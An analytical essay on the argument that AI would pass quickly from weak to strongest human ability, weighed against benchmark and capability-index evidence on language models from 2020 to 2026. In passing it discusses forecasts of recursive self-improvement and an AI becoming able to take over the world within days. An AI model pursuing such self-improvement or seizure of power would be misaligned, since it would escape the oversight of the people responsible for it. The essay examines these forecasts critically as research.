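# Slow and Broad Progress in Language Models as a Reply to Fast-Crossing Arguments

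## The argument that AI would pass through the human range quickly

The fast-crossing argument is the claim that artificial intelligence will need little time to go from thinking about as well as a weak human thinker to surpassing the strongest one. A small group of writers on AI risk developed it in the 2000s and 2010s. They cared how long this would take because it affects how well people can prepare. If machines took decades to get from the level of a slow adult to that of a great scientist, people would have time to study them, test them and build institutions around them. With only a few weeks, any precautions would have to be in place already. These writers call the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and the narrowness of the human range was one of their reasons for expecting a fast one.

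The usual reply cites language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, translate or write code. Starting with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, these models improved at many tasks at once, and for several years they looked neither clearly worse than people nor clearly better. How much this weakens the argument depends on exactly what the argument claimed, and its popular form combines claims with very different levels of support.

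### The scale from mouse to Einstein

The argument's central picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he starts from the everyday scale of intelligence, a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He then draws a longer line, on which mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end.

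Yudkowsky argues from anatomy that Einstein and the village idiot are close together in intelligence. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he attributes the gap between them to minor genetic differences, which he calls "engine tweaks". He thinks the step from a chimpanzee's brain to the village idiot's is far larger. He contrasts his scale with one that his colleague Carl Shulman had noticed was implicit in how some academics talk, which spaces mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor and Einstein evenly. After seeing Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

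Yudkowsky answered Hofstadter by filling the right-hand side of the intelligence scale with minds from science fiction, including a computer the size of a planet. He admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better argument is that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and arguing over shares of meat, and that even Einstein's brain is unlikely to be near any upper limit if it needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

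The line has no units, and the essay gives no dates or durations. In *[SEQ RERUN] My Childhood Role Model*, a later discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, readers also questioned the left end of the line, because some people with severe intellectual disabilities may do no better than an average chimpanzee, so the human and animal ranges could overlap. Others answered that "village idiot" means a simpleton, not someone with a disability. This dispute does not affect the distance from simpleton to Einstein, which is the part of the line the later argument relies on.

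### Three claims in one picture

People have drawn at least three claims from the diagram. The headroom claim is that minds far more capable than Einstein's are possible. The narrowness claim is that humans differ from one another in design much less than species do. The speed claim is that AI will therefore move quickly from the level of the village idiot to that of Einstein.

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on the width of that range and the rate of progress, not on how much room there is above Einstein. Let *W* be the width of the range, in whatever units AI developers make progress, and let *v* be the number of those units they gain in a year. The crossing takes *W*/*v* years. Machines could therefore take a century to cross the range even if the room above Einstein were enormous.

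Narrowness comes closer, since it is at least a claim about *W*. But Yudkowsky describes a width in brain anatomy and genes, while *W* in the formula is a width in effort. *The range of human intelligence*, an essay from AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, distinguishes placing minds by how well they perform from placing them by how hard it is to build a machine that performs as well. Inferring a short crossing from similar brains requires assuming that a small anatomical distance means a small engineering distance.

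The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the argument with invented numbers in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He starts with an everyday scale of intelligence on which rats score 10, chimps 30, the village idiot 60, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If computers gain two points a year, they need 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. He then objects that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like animals to chimps, only about five million from chimps to people, and no time at all from the average person to Einstein, who is a product of random variation. So he redraws the scale, with rats at 30, chimps at 60, the village idiot at 90, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. At the same two points a year, computers now get from the village idiot to Einstein in five years, and from the average person to Einstein in one.

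Even with numbers Alexander picked to make the point, crossing a narrow human range at a steady pace takes five years. Proponents' much shorter estimates, of weeks, need something that raises *v*. Alexander suggests hardware and self-improvement. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 had about two hundred times the computing power that AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, used in its championship match, so somebody could move a human-level program to a far bigger machine overnight. For self-improvement, he imagines an AI that at first makes a breakthrough in AI research every nine days and gets about a tenth faster with each one. If each interval is nine-tenths of the one before, the intervals add up to less than 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days, however many breakthroughs there are. In his scenario, the AI is making one breakthrough a second by the end of March.

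Yudkowsky's own case for speed has the same basis. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), written half a year after the essay with the diagram, he compares a bond whose interest the owner spends with one whose interest the owner reinvests. The spender's total grows as *y* = *mt*. The reinvestor's total grows in proportion to its size, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential *y* = e^(*mt*). An AI that rewrites its own thinking is in the reinvestor's position, and he expects such a loop either to die out quickly or to explode, since a gentle course in between would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape. One commenter pointed out that the equation also allows a gentle course, because *m* can take any value and a small *m* gives slow compound growth for ever. The objection seems right, but Yudkowsky did not rely much on the equation. He doubted that any mathematics could predict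 the course in numbers and made only a qualitative forecast.

The timescales that proponents attached to all this vary a good deal:

- Yudkowsky, arguing with the economist Robin Hanson, took "fast" to mean weeks or hours and not years or decades.
- Hanson summed up the same position as an AI of low ability becoming able to take over the world over, for example, a weekend.
- Alexander's FAQ has days or weeks for a fast takeoff. In its moderate case AI is still duller than a smart adult late in 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066.
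- Years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander described the fast view as allowing anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point, but not decades.

Several years inside the human range contradict most of these but are consistent with the last. Not all the proponents were certain, either. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, in the same volume as Hanson's remark, Hanson gave a probability of less than 1% to a single hand-coded AI going suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. If someone gives an event a probability of 10% or somewhat more and it doesn't happen, that doesn't make the forecast bad.

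### The reply from language models

In its strongest form the reply has two parts that depend on each other.

One part of the reply is that progress was slow. Language models did not pass the strongest human thinkers within weeks or months of reaching a level that a reasonable person could compare with a weak human thinker's. Successive frontier models, the most capable at a given date, spent years between the two levels. Yudkowsky himself conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated this distance, though with reservations that matter later.

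Progress was also broad. Slow progress in a single skill such as chess would prove little, since a defender of fast crossing can always say that chess programs are specialised tools and that general intelligence will behave differently. That reply is much weaker against language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, mostly written by people, about law, cookery, programming and everything else people write about. One model therefore picks up many skills in one run, and a better model tends to be better at most of them. So the slow crossing happened in the nearest thing to a general thinker that anyone had built. If a general machine had instead passed people quickly in every area, that would have fitted Yudkowsky's view well.

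Slow and broad progress in language models does not affect the claim that AI could go far beyond human ability, or the claim that human brains are anatomically very similar. It does count against the assumption that, because brains are so similar, AI should need little extra effort to cross the human range, and so against the forecast of speed that rests on that assumption. It is harder to judge how this progress bears on the part of the speed claim that relies on self-improvement. Human researchers did most of the work of improving language models during those years, and the fast scenario begins when they no longer do.

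Whether a model is "in the human range" depends on the task, the measure, and the group of people it is compared with. If any of these is left unspecified, nearly every model since GPT-3 is in the range by some comparison.

DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy video game StarCraft II in December 2018. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa 2019) describes complaints from many observers that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Whether AlphaStar was better than a professional depends on whether we measure strategy alone or also speed and accuracy of control.

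The choice of comparison group matters as much. An editor's note in Alexander's FAQ puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, ahead of 89% of humans on three American exams, including the bar exam. But few people ever take a bar exam, and most who do have studied law. The percentage compares GPT-4 with test takers rather than people in general, which makes the result more impressive than the note suggests. "Village idiot" and "Einstein" are even worse reference points, because there are no test results for either.

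Researchers compare models with people using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks. Models have passed the human baseline on many benchmarks. The type of model matters when interpreting these scores, because developers have changed how they raise them. For the first few years, most of the gain came from more and better pretraining. Since 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, which are trained further by reinforcement learning (practice in which success earns a reward) to work through a problem at length before answering.

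### Crossing times before language models

People could ask how quickly AI crosses the human range in particular skills long before they could ask it of a general system. In October 2020 AI Impacts published estimates of how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. Katja Grace wrote the pages on chess, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), and Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Her colleague Rick Korzekwa wrote those on StarCraft (2020) and on image classification with ImageNet (2020), a large collection of pictures for programs to label. AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for English draughts.

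| Task | Lower end | Upper end | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800, a beginner's level | 2006: Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above the best human rating of the day, 2851 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987: programs better than human beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, Ke Jie | over 30 |
| English draughts | beginner | superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: a bot could beat someone who had just learned the game | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 20 |
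| ImageNet | 2012: 15.3% error, against 19% for the median of five untrained people | 2015: 4.5% error, against 5.1% for a practised annotator | 3 |

The dates are less certain than they look. The chess figure of 800 comes from a chart in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Grace could find no source for it. The early Go levels are informed guesses, because programs of the 1980s did not enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. Korzekwa's starting date for StarCraft rests on private conversations with people who write bots. His interval also ends before AI reached the top level. The player AlphaStar beat seems to have come thirteenth in that year's championship circuit, so the figure covers the time taken to reach a high professional level, not the level of the best player alive. These uncertainties are too small to reduce decades to weeks.

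The best chess programs' ratings rose from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year after programs had passed the best humans. The ratings come from different lists, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that programs improved faster or slower within the human range than above it. Grace does not treat the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov as the end of the crossing, because winning one match does not show that a player is stronger overall. Counting it would have made the crossing nine years shorter.

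The choice of endpoints has a larger effect with Go. Alexander used the same history as evidence for a fast takeoff. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, eighteen times a world champion, by four games to one. Alexander therefore counts eighteen years from child to champion, and six months from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the greatest. Grace counts over thirty years from beginner to best. All three figures are correct but measure different stretches, and the six-month stretch was short partly because top Go ranks lie close together.

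ImageNet's crossing time of three years is the exception in the table, and ImageNet is the only entry that is not a game. Hardly anyone practises labelling pictures into a thousand categories, so the upper end of its human range is one annotator who had trained on a few hundred images, whereas chess has professionals worldwide who study from childhood. The lower end is the median score of Korzekwa and four friends, who took the test informally, without a time limit, and scored between 74% and 89%. If he had used the best score instead, the beginner's line would have been 11% error, and AlexNet, the 2012 program, would not have crossed it. The short time is thus partly a result of a narrow and loosely defined human range. Yet a defender of fast crossing can fairly answer that the games have the opposite bias, because generations of competition have widened their human range as far as it will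 go.

In the essay on human intelligence, AI Impacts considered a partly different list of five cases: chess, Go, draughts, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and physical manipulation by robots. It judged that crossing the human range takes on the order of decades, but added that the cases it knew best were all board games and that general intelligence might behave differently.

### What differences between people can show

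A tempting shortcut is to skip the crossing times and judge how hard it is to get from the bottom of the human range to the top by how much people differ.

The width of the human range in performance also depends on the task and the measure. The AI Impacts essay cites the physicist William Shockley, who found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. By contrast, a commenter in the forum thread *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* cites the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people on abilities with a true zero, such as running, and found that the ratio was surprisingly often only two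 or three. Both findings can be true because scientific output, unlike running speed, multiplies many advantages together, including training and persistence.

AI Impacts argues that even if everyone agreed on the width of the human range, it would be little evidence of how fast machines will improve. Its argument comes from genetics. Every generation of people carries some new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them, so the number in circulation settles where removal balances arrival. If many of these mutations impair thinking even slightly, people will differ noticeably in how well they think. The size of the differences depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence, and the damage an average mutation does, not on how hard it would be to design a better brain.

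So people would differ in this way whether improving on a brain is easy or very hard. An observation that is about equally likely under two hypotheses leaves the odds between them roughly unchanged. The essay compares this to breaking a random part of a machine, which often makes the machine worse but does not show that it was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A brain-dead person's brain can also be very similar in architecture to a healthy one, and nobody concludes that an AI at a brain-dead person's level could easily reach a healthy person's.

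The argument weakens Yudkowsky's inference, since similar brains no longer imply a short engineering distance. It equally weakens the use of Shockley's tenfold spread as proof that the distance is long. AI Impacts says it would help to learn where the differences come from. For instance, if people who spend more energy on thinking turned out to be substantially smarter, that would suggest that larger machines will be substantially smarter too.

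That leaves the crossing times as the better guide, but according to the essay they are less informative about the future if machine performance starts to rise in a substantially different way from before, such as through recursive self-improvement. Language models are a milder case of such a change. Engineers built the chess programs for chess, while a language model starts from what millions of people have already written, so nobody can infer its crossing time from the record of a board game.

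## Test scores against human baselines, 2020 to 2026

The record for language models consists mostly of written tests that both models and people have taken. Timing a crossing on such a test requires scores from two human groups, a weaker one to mark the start and a stronger one to mark the end. Few tests have both scores, and the human scores are often less reliable than the models' scores.

### MMLU, from GPT-3 to o1

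In September 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25% on average.

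The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on MMLU. The largest scored 43.9%, so when the exam came out it had already passed the weaker human group, which scored 34.5%. That group was made up of people without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The largest version's knowledge was very uneven, with scores of 69% on US foreign policy and 26%, barely above chance, on college chemistry.

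MMLU's higher human baseline, 89.8% for experts, is an estimate and not the score of a group that took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues based it on 95th-percentile scores on the exams that supplied the questions, such as about 87% on the medical licensing exams. Where they found no figure, they made what they call an educated guess.

GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced the company's first reasoning model, o1, gives that model's score as 90.8%. Models had thus passed the estimated expert score by September 2024 at the latest, four years after GPT-3 beat the crowd workers. The four-year gap is sensitive to the expert estimate. If Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated 86%, GPT-4 would have passed the expert score after two and a half years.

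The crowd workers' 34.5% may also be too low to represent a weak but willing thinker, since people paid per task have little reason to try hard. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) gives an example from a different task, judging whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. Native speakers hired online scored about 69%, whether or not they claimed expertise in English, while local students who spoke English as a second language scored 80.8%. A higher baseline for weak thinkers would make the crossing start later and so shorten it. If careful untrained adults would score 50% on MMLU, GPT-3 had not yet entered the human range in 2020.

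### GPT-4's exam percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it gave the model a large set of exams written for people and converted most of the scores into percentiles of human test takers. It did not train the model specifically for these exams. If some of an exam's questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI ran the exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

GPT-4's scores were spread across the whole human range. It scored at about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a US test for graduate school admission, and at about the 88th on the LSAT, the equivalent for law school. On AP English Literature, a high-school exam, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, no better than its predecessor GPT-3.5. On Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, it scored below the 5th. So no single date can mark when GPT-4 entered the human range.

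The most famous of these results came from the bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5 trailed human test takers by about 17% on the multiple-choice part. Three months later, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the whole exam. OpenAI put that score at about the 90th percentile and GPT-3.5's at about the 10th.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, asked which test-takers OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with when it reported a score at the 90th percentile. OpenAI cited no source for the figure, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Martínez found a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam that puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July, and they score much lower than July test-takers. In Illinois the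 median July score was equivalent to about 282 and the median February score to about 264.

He then kept GPT-4's score and changed the group:

- Among people who took the exam in July, GPT-4 came at about the 68th percentile.
- Among first-time takers, it came at about the 62nd.
- Among those who passed, it came at about the 48th in his abstract and the 45th in his table of results.

On the essays alone, the corresponding figures were the 48th, 42nd and 15th percentiles. Martínez had no full list of scores for first-timers or for those who passed, so he assumed that scores in both groups follow a bell curve. The researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez reproduced their multiple-choice score but questioned how they had graded the essays.

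His choice of comparison groups seems better, whatever the exact percentiles are. Someone who reads that GPT-4 beat 90% of bar exam takers will imagine 90% of future lawyers, not a group made up largely of people who failed the last time. AI appears to have gone from near the bottom to near the top of February's takers within months, but compared with people who passed, GPT-4 had only reached the middle, and its essays were still near the bottom.

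On some exams, language models have crossed the range of a sensible human comparison group very quickly. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models with 1,255 US plastic surgery residents, doctors who take an exam while training in the speciality. On the 2021 exam, GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile of the residents, and GPT-4 answered 78%, which put it at the 97th. The residents' scores are so close together that these 27 percentage points cover almost the whole group. The human range on this exam is therefore as narrow as Yudkowsky drew it, and a single new model was enough to cross it.

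### GPQA and the first reasoning models

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not help. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the tests that GPQA's makers ran on two human groups. Skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. People who held or were studying for a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding questions that the experts later judged flawed.

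Developers usually report scores on a harder subset called GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Diamond includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. Those experts therefore score 100% on Diamond by construction, so their answers can't serve as a baseline for it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of the company's own test runs, shows human baselines of 65% and 34% beside the Diamond scores, but both figures come from the full set.

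OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question and 78.0% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. GPT-4 had scored 39% when the benchmark came out. The research institute Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA runs at 2 to 3 points, so o1's lead of about eight points is unlikely to be luck. o1's 77.3% is also above the other two human baselines, 65% and 74%.

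o1's scores varied widely by subject. With one attempt per question, it got 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Its physics score was the main reason it beat the experts overall. OpenAI added that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

GPQA's crossing took eighteen months if counted from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or ten if counted from the benchmark's release in November 2023. The longer figure is more accurate, since GPT-4 could have answered the questions in March. Models kept improving afterwards, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% in Artificial Analysis's runs. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that the best models score too high for the test to separate them.

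Reasoning models made an equally large difference in programming contests. GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, scored at the 11th percentile of Codeforces competitors, while o1 scored at the 89th. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Under the contestants' rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, this model scored at the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions, it scored above the gold medal threshold. As with AlphaStar, how the model compares with humans depends on which rules people consider fair for a machine.

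### The ARC puzzles

Knowledge helps on MMLU and GPQA, and language models have a lot of it. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to require almost no knowledge. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score by any system on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of these puzzles, was only about 34%. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on a cheap setting and 88% on an expensive one that cost an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

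Chollet and colleagues write that o3 had passed the nominal human baseline. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average crowd worker's score on the public puzzles as 77%, level with o3's score on its cheap setting and below its score on the expensive one. But *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tested the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, well above o3. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored only 53% on its medium setting.

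A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported that plain language models scored 0%. The foundation tested humans more thoroughly this time, paying 407 people from many professions $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

People usually cite 60% as the human average on ARC-AGI-2, as does *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chollet and colleagues give a success rate of 62% for all attempts and 66% for the final set, or 75% when they average by puzzle. The foundation's leaderboard lists a human score of 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, though no individual solved them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a comparable human score is nearer 53%. It also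 notes that testers could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles, which would understate human ability. However, the foundation dropped every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved, which raises the human scores.

In May 2025 the best model score on ARC-AGI-2 was o3's 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues do not treat scores under 5% as meaningful. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%, above all the human averages. ARC-AGI-2 has no expert group for comparison, and defining one would be hard because neither occupation nor self-reported skill at mathematics or puzzles predicted how well testers did. Some testers did much better than others, so the best may well have scored above 85%.

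### How long the crossings took

The crossing dates in the table are based on the models that the sources above compared with people. For the surgery exam and Codeforces, the range is given in percentiles.

| Test | Human testers and their scores | Lower end | Upper end | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | crowd workers 34.5%; experts 89.8% (an estimate) | 2020: GPT-3, 43.9% | by September 2024: o1, 90.8% | up to 4 years |
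| GPQA Diamond | non-experts 34% (full set); PhD experts just under 70% (Diamond) | March 2023: GPT-4, 39% | September 2024: o1, 77.3% | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 members of the public, average about 60%; no expert group | May 2025: o3, 3.0%, still far below the average | by February 2026: Gemini 3 Deep Think, about 85%, above the average only | about 9 months from near zero to above average |
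| Plastic surgery exam | 1,255 residents | late 2022: GPT-3.5, 3rd percentile | March 2023: GPT-4, 97th percentile | about 4 months |
| Codeforces | contest competitors | March 2023: GPT-4, below 5th percentile | September 2024: o1, 89th percentile | 18 months |

Four of the five tests took eighteen months or less, and two of those took under a year. MMLU took longer and is also the broadest, ranging from school arithmetic to professional medicine. Its expert score is 55 points above the crowd workers' score, while a range of 27 points nearly covered the surgeons' scores.

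Models took much longer to cross the whole set of tests than to cross most of the individual tests, because the crossings started and ended at different times. If the crossing of test *i* runs from date *a*ᵢ to date *b*ᵢ, the crossing of the whole set lasts max *b*ᵢ − min *a*ᵢ, which is never shorter than the longest single crossing. Here it runs from September 2020 to February 2026, nearly five and a half years, even counting ARC-AGI-2 as finished when a model had beaten only the average person. Including SimpleBench, a common-sense test with questions that tend to mislead models, would make it longer still. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that models had spent a year and a half climbing close to the average human score on SimpleBench. By then models had been ahead of PhD experts on GPQA for well over a year.

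The longer figure is the relevant one for the fast-crossing argument, because that argument concerns a general thinker. Defenders of fast crossing can still fairly cite the single tests, which suggest that once a model enters the human range on a particular exam, it often passes nearly everyone within a model generation or two.

The longer figure also has a weakness, since adding a test to the set can lengthen the total but never shorten it. Test makers tend to write new tests where models still fail, so their choices account for some of the five and a half years. Weak comparison groups can make a single crossing look quicker than it was, as happened with the bar exam. These biases have opposite effects, and this table offers no good way to tell which is larger.

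### Tests without a human score

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, is missing from the table because it has no measured human baseline. If a model's score on it rose from 5% to 95% in a year, the model would clearly have improved a great deal, but nobody could say which people it had passed. Most people, and probably most mathematicians working outside their own speciality, would score close to zero, so a model at 5% might already be ahead of the typical mathematician, and most of the rise would then be above the human range. But if a strong mathematician with a week for each problem could solve nearly all of them, almost all of the rise would be within the human range. Distinguishing these cases would require a human score that specifies who the people were, how long they had and whether they could work together.

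Epoch AI's newer set, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so the human score is zero. A model that solves one has done something no person had managed, but since no human scores above another, the test can't measure how quickly models go from matching weaker humans to matching stronger ones.

Competitions avoid both difficulties because people enter them anyway. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. The contestants' scores therefore provide a human baseline from a known group under known rules, though the group is small and highly selected.

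## Putting many tests, and people, on one scale

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so no single test covers the whole period from GPT-3 to the models of late 2026. To compare models over longer periods, Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index is the best evidence that language models improved steadily. But it includes no human scores, so on its own it can't show when models entered or left the human range. Another group added human scores in 2026.

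### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. If enough pupils sat both an easy exam and a hard one, examiners can work out how much harder the hard one was. They can then compare a pupil who sat only the easy exam with one who sat only the hard one.

Each model *m* gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark *b* gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The method predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

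score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0% to near 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, *α*, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, *α* is large, and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

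Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They used a standard fitting program to find the values of every *C*, *D* and *α* together that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since those do little to link the benchmarks to one another. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume a steady rise over time.

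The numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and 150 to GPT-5. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable, just as 23 degrees Celsius is not 15% hotter than 20.

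Ho and colleagues give each model a single number for simplicity, though they don't believe one number can fully represent a model. The number predicts scores fairly well, but its errors follow a pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a later example. GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scored 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167. A principal component analysis, a way of counting how many separate dimensions the scores contain, also finds a smaller dimension beside the main one.

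### The trend and the change in 2024

Most of the figures below come from the table Epoch AI published in September 2026, and the last comes from Lee. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| Model | Release | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
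| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | |

Epoch AI refits everything whenever new results come in, so a model's score can change. GPT-4 has scored 125.8 and 126.2 in different editions, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 167 and 166.

For almost a year after GPT-4, the frontier hardly moved on this measure, although GPT-4's interval is nine points wide and could hide a gain of several points. Since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 16 points in thirteen months, or about 15 a year, so the fast gains of 2026 on individual tests don't appear as a break in the index. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's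 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That model and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 now top the index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

The one bend that researchers report in the trend is in 2024. Epoch AI puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. Ho and colleagues had found nearly the same thing on their original scale. They used a program to fit two straight lines and find the date where they meet, which came out as April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. One of their units is worth roughly 24 of today's points, so those rates are about 8 and 16 points a year.

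The evidence for this bend is weaker than the agreement between the two estimates suggests. They share most of their data. Ho and colleagues also tested their procedure on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 54% in the worst conditions. With a 38% false alarm rate, a reported acceleration could multiply the odds of a real one by at most 1 ÷ 0.38, or about 2.6, even if the procedure never missed one. In the real data, the ratio of the two rates was 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for reporting an acceleration.

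Doubling the pace would matter a good deal for forecasts, but progress would still be much slower than the crossing in weeks or hours that Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Why single tests move fast on a steady index

Models overtook people on several exams within months, while the index rises steadily. The formula shows how both can be true.

A benchmark with an assumed slope *α* of one-third per index point has a curve with a scale of 3 points. A model scores 10% when it is 3 × ln 9 = 6.6 points below the benchmark's difficulty and 90% when it is 6.6 points above, so climbing from 10% to 90% takes 13.2 points. At 15 points a year, that is 0.88 of a year, or about ten and a half months. On a steeper test, with a scale of 1.5 points, the climb would take just over five months.

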